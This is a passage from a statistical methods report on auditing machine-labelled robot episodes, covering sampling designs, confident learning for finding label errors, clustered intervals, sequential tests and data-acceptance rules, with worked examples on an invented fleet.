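With *τ* = 0.5, every episode keeps at least half the chance it would have in a random draw, and no weight can be more than twice as large as in that draw. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) choose the mixture from the data. Their method estimates the machine's errors, allows for those estimates being wrong, and picks the mixture with the smallest worst-case variance. They tested it on a post-election survey with a model trained on too little data. Sampling by the model's uncertainty gave less precise estimates than random sampling, while the robust mixture gave more precise estimates than both. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) address the same weakness by learning a smoother sampling rule from the uncertainty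 scores.

These methods control the variance, but a sample can still miss the rare events on which its interval depends. Wu and colleagues already used *τ* = 0.5 in the fraud test. If all 39 confidently missed frauds had the minimum sampling probability of 1.25%, about 61% of samples would have contained none of them, compared with 37% for a random draw. This is a pessimistic case, because some of the 39 probably had a higher chance. In the invented fleet, a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five low-risk contacts would require a sampling probability of 45%, or about 44,000 checks.

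The more dependable remedy is to replace the normal approximation with an exact bound. The auditor can use the model to find likely contacts, but reserve part of the budget for a simple random sample of the low-risk group and calculate the bound from that sample. If reviewers sample the high-risk group instead of watching all of it, each group needs its own bound. Adding two 97.5% bounds gives a bound on the total that holds with at least 95% confidence.

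Financial auditors face a similar problem when they look for misstated amounts among thousands of transactions. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu, et al., 2023) constructs *confidence sequences* for model-guided samples, which are intervals that remain valid however often the auditor looks at the results. The audit can therefore stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. If the model's guesses are unrelated to the true amounts, the method gradually stops relying on them. It would suit a robot audit in which reviewers keep checking until the bound is low enough but, like the rule of three, it can't produce a low bound from a few hundred checks.

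### How well people and software recognize contact

A search found no contact-label audits that randomly sampled unflagged episodes from a real robot fleet to count missed contacts with people. The closest work in robotics tests whether contact can be recognized at all.

In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) simulated 2,940 episodes in which a robot and a person share a home. The simulator recorded every contact. Three vision-language models used images from three moments in each clip to classify the robot as moving safely, touching its surroundings or touching the person. The test had 150 clips of each kind. The main score was macro-F1, which combines the share of each class's clips that a labeler finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct, then averages the result over the three classes.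 The best model scored 56%, and a human expert who saw the same kind of images scored 74%.

The expert did worst on contact between the robot and its surroundings, scoring 34% when only the robot's and the person's own cameras were available. No camera showed the whole robot, and light contact left no visible trace. A reviewer with the complete video should do better than someone shown only three moments, but can't see a touch that no camera recorded. For such contacts, even thousands of clean checks would not justify the rule-of-three bound.

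The models also mislabelled 24% of the easiest safe clips as collisions, averaged over models and image types. At that rate, a labeler that saw one clip per episode would flag about 24,000 of the invented fleet's contact-free episodes.

In simulation, direct contact measurements work much better. *SafeStage* counts a contact only if its force exceeds 0.1 newtons for several frames. It also checks which objects are involved, because a gripper has to touch the object it is moving. In the comparison with 240 human-reviewed attempts, 95.8% of the violations that the automatic checks reported were real, and the checks found 98.8% of all violations. These percentages correspond to 160 of 162 violations found and seven false alarms among the other 78 attempts. Violations were very common in this sample but are rare in the invented fleet, where the same 9% false-alarm rate would produce about 9,000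 false flags for 100 real contacts.

Real robots rarely have such complete measurements. For one data set, *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) labels a frame as unsafe if the robot's bumper registers contact or a pedestrian is closer than 0.6 meters, and checks these reference labels by hand against video. For another data set, the labels come from a laser scanner at the front of the robot, with a limit of 0.35 meters. Such signals are good for defining risk strata but weaker as reference labels for contact, because a person can stand close without being touched, and a front scanner cannot detect someone behind the robot.

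Researchers have looked for rare events in driving data on a much larger scale. The SHRP 2 study recorded more than a million hours of driving by over 3,000 drivers (*ScVLM*, 2024). Software searched the recordings for unusual vehicle movements, and people then checked the candidates on video. This process found about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes, according to *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024). *A Method for Vehicle Collision Risk Assessment through Inferring Driver's Braking Actions* (2020) describes the same procedure in another driving data set, where reviewers deleted any candidate that was not a near-crash.

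The video check removes false alarms, but like any audit of only flagged cases, it can't show how many events the software missed. The search can also distort conclusions about the events. Nearly all the near-crashes in the 2020 paper involved hard braking, but a search based on sudden movements would probably miss a near-crash in which the driver didn't react.

SHRP 2 also includes about 32,000 randomly sampled stretches of routine driving, which reviewers labelled from video. The researchers drew this sample to compare with the crashes, but it could also test the search. If reviewers had looked for missed near-crashes in all 32,000 stretches and found none, the rule of three would put the rate of misses below about one in 10,700. Assuming 20 seconds per stretch, a million hours contain 180 million stretches, so the search could still have missed almost 17,000 near-crashes, more than twice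 as many as it found.

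## Finding individual wrong labels with confident learning

An engineer who wants to train a policy on the hypothetical fleet's 80,000 machine-labeled successes would want to remove the 8,000 false ones first. A corrected success rate doesn't identify which labels are wrong, and reviewing episodes at random would find them only slowly.

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to choose episodes that are more likely to be mislabelled. The method produces a list of suspected labels and an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The list can save time even when the estimate is far off, because it only has to contain more errors than a random selection would. The estimate also has to account for the errors the list misses.

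### From probabilities to a list of suspects

The method needs a classifier that gives each episode a probability of success and a probability of failure. The detector's own scores won't work because they always match its labels. If the detector labels an episode a success whenever its success score is above 0.5, that episode's failure probability is always below 0.5. The engineer therefore trains a second classifier on the machine labels, using the video or other sensor data.

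A classifier may memorize the labels of the episodes it trains on, so each episode's probabilities have to be *out-of-sample*, meaning they come from a classifier that did not train on that episode. Cross-validation provides these probabilities. The engineer divides the episodes into, say, four groups, trains a classifier on three, applies it to the fourth, and repeats this until each group has been held out once.

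Next, each class gets a threshold, which is the average probability of that class among the episodes that have its label:

*t*(success) = average success probability of the machine-labelled successes

*t*(failure) = average failure probability of the machine-labelled failures

Suppose the thresholds are 0.85 for success and 0.70 for failure. An episode counts as a confident success if its success probability is at least 0.85, and as a confident failure if its failure probability is at least 0.70. (With lower thresholds, an episode could reach both. It would then count only toward the class with the higher probability.)

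| Machine label | Success probability | Failure probability | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| success | 0.90 | 0.10 | confident success, label not suspected |
| success | 0.25 | 0.75 | confident failure, label suspected |
| success | 0.60 | 0.40 | counted nowhere |
| success | 0.35 | 0.65 | counted nowhere |
| failure | 0.92 | 0.08 | confident success, label suspected |

An episode with a failure probability of 0.65 is more likely a failure than a success according to the classifier, but it is still below the failure threshold. Separate thresholds for each class are useful because classifiers are often more confident about one class than the other, especially when one class is much more common.

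The engineer then counts the confident episodes. For the whole fleet, the counts might be:

| | Confident success | Confident failure | Counted nowhere | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine: success | 45,000 | 3,000 | 32,000 | 80,000 |
| Machine: failure | 900 | 8,100 | 11,000 | 20,000 |

The 3,000 and the 900 make up a list of 3,900 suspects. To estimate the total number of errors, the method assumes that the uncounted episodes in each row split in the same proportions as the counted ones, and scales each row up to its known total. This gives 80,000 × 3,000 / 48,000 = 5,000 false successes and 20,000 × 900 / 9,000 = 2,000 missed successes. As shares of all episodes, the results form the *joint table* of given and true labels:

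| | Estimated true success | Estimated true failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Machine: success | 75% | 5% |
| Machine: failure | 2% | 18% |

According to this table, 7% of the labels are wrong. The true figure is 11%, but the calculation would not reveal the difference because it uses no human labels.

Finally, the engineer ranks the suspects by subtracting the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the given label. The suspected success in the first table scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50 and the suspected failure scores 0.08 − 0.92 = −0.84, so reviewers would watch the suspected failure first.

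### Conditions for finding every error

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that, under certain conditions, the method flags every wrong label and no correct ones. The main condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. In the invented fleet, every real failure would need to have the same 32% chance of being labelled a success, whether the arm missed the object entirely or left a plug half inserted.

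If that were so, even a perfect classifier could not predict which failures the detector mislabels. Trained on the machine labels, it would give every real failure a failure probability of 0.68 and every real success a success probability of 0.96. The thresholds would be

*t*(success) = 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.32 = 0.896

*t*(failure) = 0.85 × 0.68 + 0.15 × 0.04 = 0.584

Every real success would reach only the success threshold, and every real failure would reach only the failure threshold, so the method would sort all 100,000 episodes correctly and find all 11,000 wrong labels.

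It could do this even with a detector that mislabels most failures. If specificity were 0.40, every real failure would have a failure probability of 0.40, so choosing the more probable class would label every episode a success. But the failure threshold would drop to 0.32, so the method would still separate the two classes. With two classes, the detector only has to label real successes "success" more often than real failures. The classifier's probabilities can also be wrong for every episode, as long as each stays on the correct side of its threshold and no episode reaches both thresholds.

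### Repeated mistakes that the classifier learns

Robot success detectors don't meet the main condition. Guardian, for example, recognizes some kinds of failure much more reliably than others.

Suppose the detector labels 90% of half-inserted plugs as successes, and the second classifier can recognize such plugs in the video. The classifier then learns from the machine labels to give these episodes a success probability of about 0.90 and a failure probability of about 0.10. Because 0.10 is far below the failure threshold of 0.70, the method doesn't flag the false successes. It does flag the other 10% of the plugs, which the detector correctly labelled as failures, because their success probability is above the success threshold of 0.85.

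Training on more episodes would not help, because the classifier would learn the detector's repeated mistakes more exactly. Adding force readings alone would not help either, because the classifier would still learn from the same labels. With a failure threshold of 0.70, an accurate classifier finds false successes only among kinds of failure that the detector labels correctly at least 70% of the time.

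*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a clear case of this in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents. The test portion contains 54 copies of a placeholder page saying that an image is not available online. None of the 16 categories fits the page, but 43 of the copies are labeled "advertisement". The researchers trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 predicted "advertisement" for every copy, so they disagreed with the labels of only the other 11.

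### Measured precision and recall

Two rates describe how good a suspect list is. *Precision* is the share of suspected labels that are really wrong, and *recall* is the share of all wrong labels that the list contains.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang measured precision and recall on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after changing 20% or 40% of the training labels. Precision was 67% to 78% and recall was 84% to 91%. These results are close to a best case, because they chose each wrong label at random with probabilities that depended only on the true class, as the proof assumes.

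The RVL-CDIP audit, published in October 2026, tested the method on naturally occurring errors. Seven student volunteers spent about two years comparing every document with written criteria for its category, and the project lead reviewed every label they rejected or were unsure about. Of the 40,000 test documents, 11.8% had a label that was wrong or remained unclear. Larson and Leach then applied confident learning to the same documents, using probabilities from 11 classifiers trained on the separate training set.

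Depending on the classifier, the method estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong. Precision was 40% to 57%, so a suspected label was three to five times as likely to be wrong as a randomly chosen one. But recall was only 10.5% to 23%. In the "letter" category, 31% of the labels were wrong, and the suspect lists contained only about 12% of these errors. Most of the letters that the reviewers could relabel were really memos, and this mistake is repeated in the training labels. The reviewers' labels aren't perfect either, since their agreement on a sample gave a kappa of 0.74, but that seems unlikely to explain why they found two to six times as many errors as the method estimated.

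The most accurate classifier in the audit produced the lowest estimate and the lowest recall, perhaps because it had also learned the labelling mistakes best. A simpler rule, which flags every page whose label differs from the classifier's top prediction, had a recall of 23.5% to 38% with only slightly lower precision. An engineer who has time to review more pages may therefore find more wrong labels without the thresholds.

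*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied the method to ten widely used data sets of images, text and sound. Five crowd workers judged each flagged label, except in the two largest sets, where they judged a random sample of the flagged labels. Each worker saw the given label and the classifier's alternative in random order and chose one, both or neither. The given label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. Precision averaged 51% and ranged from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for sound clips.

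*Wake Vision*, a data set for deciding whether a photograph contains a person, is closer to success detection because it has only two classes. Banbury, Njor and colleagues (2024) checked every suspect label in its validation and test sets.

| Wake Vision set | Images | Suspected | Really wrong | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Validation | 18,582 | 632 | 81 | 13% |
| Test | 51,282 | 1,672 | 267 | 16% |

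They concluded that the method would take too much human work on their much larger training sets, and paid for people to relabel the validation and test sets completely. The 81 corrections changed only 0.4% of the validation labels. One of the training sets, whose labels also came from human-drawn boxes around people, had an estimated error rate of 6.8%, so the method probably missed many errors in the validation set.

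The length of the list also depends heavily on the classifier. Kertész (2021), in *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset*, ran confident learning on the same 50,000 photographs with ten different classifiers. The least accurate, which agreed with 56% of the labels, flagged 13,716 of them as suspect, while the most accurate, which agreed with 81%, flagged 4,658. Neither number measures the error rate, because a weak classifier flags many labels as a result of its own mistakes, and a strong one may have learned the labels' mistakes.

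None of these tests used robot or driving recordings, so they don't establish what precision or recall to expect on a fleet.

### Random checks of both groups

To measure the error rate, reviewers need to check random samples of both the suspected and the unsuspected labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller did this for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Experts reviewed one random image with a suspected label and one with an unsuspected label from each class, except in 66 classes that had no suspected labels. They found problems with 41.4% of the suspected labels and 16.0% of the unsuspected ones.

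Crowd workers had already confirmed errors in about 6% of all photographs by checking only the suspected ones. Unsuspected photographs made up 89% of the set, so a 16% error rate among them adds about 14 percentage points, for a total of about 20%. The suspected photographs therefore contained less than a third of the errors. More than half of the problems in the unsuspected group were photographs that showed both the labelled object and something from another class, so the total depends partly on whether these count as errors.

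Drawing one suspect from each class also distorts the precision estimate, because classes with few suspects count as much as classes with many. The crowd workers found errors in 42% of the suspects that the experts reviewed, but in 54% of all suspects. Sampling at random from the whole suspect list avoids this problem.

For the invented fleet, reviewers could check 200 of the 3,900 suspects and 800 of the other episodes:

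| Group | Episodes | Checked | Wrong labels found | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspected | 3,900 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 2,340 |
| Not suspected | 96,100 | 800 | 72 (9%) | about 8,650 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 192 | about 10,990 |

Weighting the two groups by their size gives an error rate of 11.0%, with a 95% interval from 9.1% to 12.9%. This estimate is valid even if the suspect list is bad, because it uses only human labels of random episodes. The list hardly improves the estimate's precision, since 1,000 random checks across the whole fleet would give an interval of almost the same width. It is much more useful for finding errors. Reviewers who watched all 3,900 suspects would find about 2,340 wrong labels, compared with about 430 in 3,900 random episodes.

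### What remains after correcting the suspects

Correcting every suspect would still leave about 8,650 wrong labels in the invented fleet. Checking only the suspects can't reveal this number, because it leaves the other 96,100 episodes unexamined. An engineer who trusted the joint table's estimate of 7,000 errors would expect about 4,660 to remain. The 800 random checks give a range of about 6,900 to 10,700 remaining errors.

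Correcting only the labels flagged as suspect can make the success rate less accurate. Suppose a detector produces 100,000 labels, including 5,000 false successes and 5,000 missed successes, so the errors cancel out and the reported success rate is correct. If reviewers corrected 3,000 of the false successes but only 500 of the missed ones, the reported rate would fall to 2.5 points below the true rate. Prediction-powered inference instead uses a random sample to correct the overall rate.

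Deleting all suspects without review can improve a model trained on the remaining data. When Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang did this on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels changed, the accuracy of a newly trained model rose from 78% to 91%. The improvement on ImageNet, with its original labels, was much smaller. However, deleting suspects also removes correctly labelled examples that look unusual. In the audit of ten data sets, one suspect was a correctly labelled photograph of an airplane, taken from inside the cockpit. In robot data, a similar example might be a successful grasp from an uncommon angle, which could be especially useful for training.

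Automatic relabelling is harder to evaluate. Kertész changed 3,565 ImageNet labels and removed another 2,471 images. A label was changed when at least half of the ten classifiers flagged it and they suggested no more than two alternatives between them. The classifiers' accuracy was 7 to 11 points higher on the cleaned set. But the changes were based on the same classifiers' outputs, so their agreement with the labels would have risen whether or not the new labels were right.

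### Training the classifier on human labels

A classifier can learn that a half-inserted plug is a failure only from episodes labeled that way. The engineer can train it on the machine labels first, then fine-tune it on human-checked episodes. This should move its predicted probabilities closer to the reference labels. An episode is then suspect if the classifier assigns its machine label a very low probability. Bedi's detectors, which were trained on the true outcomes, found most of the false peg insertions in simulation.

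Banbury and colleagues tested this two-stage training at a much larger scale. Their bigger training set has 5.8 million images with an estimated 15.2% wrong labels, and the cleaner one has 1.2 million images with 6.8% wrong labels.

| Training data | Accuracy on the human-labelled test set |
|---|---:|
| Larger set only | 80.8% |
| Cleaner set only | 84.9% |
| Larger set, then cleaner set | 85.7% |

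The experiment doesn't show that a small audit would provide enough examples. Its cleaner set is over 1,000 times the size of a 1,000-check audit, and the experiment measured the trained model's accuracy, not how many wrong labels it could find. In 1,000 random checks of the invented fleet, reviewers would find about 80 false successes. If one in ten of these were a half-inserted plug, the classifier would have only about eight examples of that error to learn from.

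Once random checks reveal a repeated mistake, reviewers can look for more episodes of the same kind and use them for training. They should leave these hand-picked episodes out of any estimate of the error rate. They should also check the new suspect list by randomly sampling both suspected and unsuspected episodes, using human labels kept out of the classifier's training.

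## Dependent episodes, changed conditions and acceptance decisions

Suppose each of the invented fleet's 500 robots recorded 200 of its 100,000 episodes. To save time, the auditor picks 20 robots at random and reviews 20 random episodes from each. Of these 400 episodes, 300 succeeded. The usual formula gives a success rate of 75% with a 95% interval from 70.8% to 79.2%, which excludes the machine rate of 80%.

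This interval is too narrow. A robot with a worn gripper or a badly lit shelf tends to fail repeatedly, so its twentieth episode adds less information than its first.

### Episodes from the same robot

The *intraclass correlation*, *ρ*, measures how alike the episodes in a group are. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. With a success rate of 75%, a *ρ* of 0.1 means that the robots' own success rates have a standard deviation of about 14 points. The *design effect* is the factor by which this similarity increases the variance of an estimate. For *m* checks per robot, it is

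1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9

The 400 checks therefore give about as much information as 400 / 2.9 = 138 independent checks. The standard error rises from 2.2 to 3.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from 67.8% to 82.2%, which includes the machine rate.

In practice, most intraclass correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. That range is wide, so a robot fleet needs its own estimate. Even a very small correlation matters in large groups. With 1,000 checks per robot and a *ρ* of 0.01, the design effect is 11. If the number of checks varies between robots, the auditor can use the average for *m*, or the largest number to be cautious.

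Auditors may still want to sample by robot, for example because someone has to travel to each machine to inspect the plugs it inserted. With the same 400 checks and a *ρ* of 0.1, visiting more robots gives much better precision:

| Robots | Checks per robot | Design effect | Equivalent independent checks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 | 1 | 1.0 | 400 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.3 | 308 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.9 | 138 |
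| 5 | 80 | 8.9 | 45 |
| 2 | 200 | 20.9 | 19 |

Reviewing all 4,000 episodes from the original 20 robots would be worth only about 191 independent checks.

An auditor who draws 400 episodes at random from the complete list of 100,000 doesn't need this correction to describe that list, even if each robot's episodes are very similar. The correction matters when the auditor samples only some of the robots or generalizes to robots or shifts that are not on the list.

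### The cluster bootstrap

The *cluster bootstrap* accounts for this similarity without a separate estimate of *ρ*. It works like the bootstrap for ratios, except that the auditor redraws whole robots instead of single episodes. All the checks from a chosen robot stay together and keep their sampling weights.

In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method on simulated robots with altered cameras, controllers and other hardware settings. Their pooled success rate came from 168,000 episodes of 40 tasks. Treating the episodes as independent gave a 95% interval from 0.765 to 0.769. Resampling whole tasks gave 0.742 to 0.789, about as wide as the interval 1,200 independent episodes would give. They compared policies on the same resampled tasks, because separate draws would have added differences in task difficulty that weren't in the experiment.

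The auditor also has to choose which groups to resample. Maheshwari (2026), in *Prediction or Persistence?*, compared several groupings in a test of video models with 27,000 trials. The interval for the best model's accuracy was ±0.53 points when resampling individual trials, ±0.78 when resampling continuous stretches of activity, ±1.12 for whole videos and ±1.19 for the people filmed. Grouping by video captured nearly all the dependence. An auditor could compare shifts, robots and sites in the same way.

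With few groups, the bootstrap becomes unreliable. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which tests a model of robot dynamics, notes that four recordings allow only 256 distinct resamples. As a cross-check, an auditor can calculate one success rate per robot and compute an interval from the spread of those rates, using the *t*-distribution to allow for the small number of robots. *SayDo* (2026), a robot safety benchmark with 11 tasks, reports an 11.4-point difference between two test settings, with a bootstrap interval of 3.6 to 21.2 points and a *t*-interval of 0.9 to 21.9 points. With either method, a fleet with three sites gives very little evidence about a fourth.

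Prediction-powered inference must also account for clustering. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested it on television news, where software identified politicians on screen. The standard 95% intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time, while a version that allowed for clustering could reach 95%. The clustered version adds up the deviations within each group and calculates the variance from those totals. A group may contain both checked and unchecked items, but every item in it must have the same chance of being checked. An audit that checks machine-labeled failures at a higher rate than machine-labeled successes would need a weighted version.

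### Labels already used for tuning

Audit labels are also useful for improving the detector, but a detector tuned on them will score higher on them than on the rest of the fleet. Suppose an engineer tries 20 prompts on the same 400 random checks, and each prompt's true accuracy across the fleet is 89%. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 92% on average. Similar prompts would produce a smaller false gain, but the engineer's choice would still depend partly on luck.

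The simplest remedy is a *held-out* set. Before anyone tunes the detector, the auditor randomly divides the checks into 200 for tuning and 200 for a final test. The test labels stay hidden until the engineer has finalized the model, prompt and cut-off. If the engineer changes the detector after seeing the result, the next test needs new checks. Testing on 200 labels instead of all 400 makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large.

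*Cross-fitting* avoids most of this loss when the goal is to estimate the success rate. The auditor divides the 400 random checks into five groups of 80. For each group, the engineer trains a detector on the other 320 labels and runs it on that group and on the whole fleet. If *M*ₖ is that detector's average label for the fleet, *m*ₖ its average on the group left out, and *y*ₖ the group's average reference label, the estimate is the average of

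*M*ₖ + (*y*ₖ − *m*ₖ)

over the five groups. Each correction comes from episodes that the detector did not train on, and all 400 labels contribute. If episodes from one robot are much alike, they should all go into the same group. Otherwise, the detector could learn a robot's camera view from some episodes and have an unfair advantage on the others.

The resulting error rates are for five slightly different detectors. An engineer who then trains a final version on all 400 labels still needs new checks to measure its error rates directly.

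### Repeated looks at the results

Reviewers often want to stop once the answer seems clear, but stopping this way makes an ordinary 95% interval unreliable. If they calculate one at ten evenly spaced points and stop as soon as it excludes a claimed rate, they will reject a true claim about 19% of the time, not 5%.

If the number of looks is fixed in advance, the auditor can divide the permitted error among them. With five looks and a 99% interval at each, the chance that at least one interval excludes the true rate is at most 5%. These intervals are about 1.3 times as wide as 95% intervals.

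Sequential methods allow a look after every check. One way to construct them is through a series of imaginary bets. Suppose a group of machine-labelled successes may be used only if its false-success share is below 12%. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money, multiplies it by 0.94/0.88 = 1.068 for each confirmed success, and halves it for each false one. If the true share is exactly 12%, the average multiplier is

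0.88 × 1.068 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 1

So the bet is fair if the share is at the limit and loses money on average if it is higher. In either case, the chance that the balance ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore pass the group when the balance reaches that level, with at most a 5% chance of passing a group at or above the limit, however often anyone checks the balance.

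A group with no false successes would pass after 46 checks, and one with a true false-success share of 4% would pass after about 85 on average. These multipliers suit shares well below the limit. A group with a 10% share would usually never pass, but with smaller bets designed for that share it would pass after about 1,500 checks on average. Testing every possible share this way and keeping those not yet rejected gives a confidence sequence, the kind of interval introduced for financial audits.

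The bets assume that reviewers draw each episode at random from the whole group. Watching a single robot's recordings in order would break this assumption. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which describes a simulated factory where each job starts from the state the previous one left, warns that sequential tests must also account for dependence between jobs in the same run.

### When an old audit stops applying

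An audit describes the episodes that were on the list when the sample was drawn. A physical change can matter a lot. In simulations by Cui and colleagues, moving the main camera to a new mount nearly halved the success rate at the middle of five severity levels, while errors in the arm position reported to the policy made almost no difference.

If moving a camera halved the invented fleet's success rate, the false-success share would rise from 10% to 36% even with the detector's sensitivity and specificity unchanged. Both would probably change too, because the detector also uses the new images.

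Some changes call for new checks immediately:

| Change | What to check |
|---|---|
| New task or type of object | A random sample of the new episodes, as a separate stratum |
| New or moved camera | A random sample from the affected robots |
| New policy or control rate | A new random sample, including machine successes and machine failures |
| New detector, prompt or cut-off | Old held-out episodes, if nobody has tuned on them and the fleet is unchanged; otherwise new ones |
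| New success rule | All reference labels that the change could affect |

The table includes control rate because, as *Physical AI* notes, changing it alters the system under evaluation even if the policy stays the same.

Gradual changes are harder to notice, so the auditor should keep checking a small random sample. For the invented fleet, this could be 50 machine-labelled successes a week. If 10% of machine-labelled successes are false, reviewers would expect to find five in the sample. The auditor could decide in advance to enlarge the sample whenever reviewers find ten or more.

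If the share stays at 10%, this rule causes a false alarm about once every 41 weeks. If it rises to 20%, the rule has a 56% chance of detecting the change in the first week and an 80% chance within two weeks. At 30%, the chance in the first week is 96%. A rise to 13% would often go unnoticed for weeks, so it also makes sense to review the combined results each quarter. A quarter's 650 checks give a standard error of about 1.2 points.

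After an alarm, the auditor might draw another 200 episodes from the same week, spread across tasks and cameras. The new estimate should use only these 200, because the 50 that set off the alarm probably overstate the problem. To notice a rise in missed successes, the auditor would need a weekly sample of episodes that the machine labelled as failures.

### Deciding whether to use the data

Suppose the fleet's owner accepts machine-labelled successes for training only if fewer than 12% are false. Reviewers check 200 and find 20 false successes. The measured share of 10% is below 12%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 6.2% to 15.0%, so the sample does not yet show that the true share is below 12%. If the 200 checks came from only 20 robots with a *ρ* of 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 105 independent checks, and the interval's upper end would be about 17%. *What AI Red-Team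 Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cautions that using an effective sample size in an ordinary binomial formula is only a rough approximation, and recommends a model in which the rate varies between groups.

A sensible rule passes the group if the whole interval is below the limit, fails it if the whole interval is above the limit, and otherwise leaves it undecided. Cui and colleagues used a similar rule for hardware changes, counting a change as harmless only if the whole interval for the share of original success that remained was above 95%. The mildest changes passed, with an interval from 97.8% to 98.4%, and the next level failed, with an interval from 89.6% to 91.6%. They explain that failing to find a significant loss isn't evidence of harmlessness, because the experiment may have been too small.

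With 200 checks, the invented group would pass only if reviewers found 14 or fewer false successes. A group whose true share of false successes is 10% has about a 9% chance of passing. It would need about 2,000 independent checks to have an 80% chance.

The owner can also change which episodes go into training. The table uses the earlier divisions of the fleet by confidence and task, and assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

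| Option | Episodes to check or review | Successes kept | False successes kept | Real successes lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| More checks, no other change | about 2,000 | 80,000 | 8,000 (10%) | 0 |
| Keep only high-confidence labels | 200 | 60,000 | 2,400 (4%) | 14,400 |
| Review every low-confidence success | 20,000 | 74,400 | 2,400 (3.2%) | 0 |
| Review every machine success | 80,000 | 72,000 | 0 | 0 |
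| Exclude all contact tasks | 200 | 47,000 | 1,000 (2.1%) | 26,000 |

More checks can show that the data meet the limit, but they correct only the few labels that reviewers see. Raising the confidence threshold takes the least work to get cleaner data. About 150 of the original 200 checks would have high-confidence labels, and about six of those would be false successes. The exact interval would be 1.5% to 8.5%, so this group would pass without further review. This holds only if the auditor chose the threshold before seeing the reference labels. If the engineer tried several thresholds and kept one that passed, the result would need confirmation on new checks.

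The threshold also discards a fifth of the real successes, probably including many of the difficult ones from which the policy could learn most. Reviewing the 20,000 low-confidence successes would recover them and take about 333 hours at one minute each. Reviewing all 80,000 would take about 1,333 hours, and the labels would still contain any errors the reviewers make. Excluding contact tasks makes sense if video doesn't show whether they succeeded, but then the policy learns nothing from its own successful insertions. If the owner can spare 333 hours, reviewing the low-confidence successes seems the best of these choices.

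### A corrected total and the training labels

Correcting the success rate from 80% to 75% leaves the 8,000 false successes in the training data labeled "success". In the earlier audit of 200 machine successes and 200 machine failures, reviewers could directly correct 50 of the 11,000 wrong labels.

Navasardyan and colleagues distinguish between a misleading evaluation, a noisy reward and a failed attempt retained as training data. An accurate total fixes only the misleading evaluation. Ranking suspected errors can help reviewers find some of the wrong labels, but they need to check a new random sample of the cleaned data before they can report how many remain.

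### What an audit report should state

*Physical AI* cites research that found inadequate reporting of trial counts, starting conditions, success criteria, uncertainty and types of failure in robot learning. An audit report should cover these, along with the details of the machine labels and the draw:

- the dates, robots, sites, tasks and cameras covered, and the number of attempts with no usable recording
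- the versions of the policy and the detector, with the detector's prompt and cut-off
- the written success rule, the evidence reviewers saw, their agreement before discussion and the number of unclear episodes
- the size of each stratum, the number of episodes drawn from it, the method of selection and the random seed
- the table of machine and reference labels for each stratum, so that others can recalculate the rates
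- each estimated rate with its denominator, interval and method, including how the analysis handled episodes from the same robot or site
- any use of the reference labels for training or tuning, and the checks kept separate from it
- the number of times anyone looked at the results, and the rule for stopping
- the types of failure that the detector mislabelled
- the acceptance limit, the date on which the owner set it, and the decision for each group of episodes
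- the changes that would require new checks, and the schedule for the recurring sample
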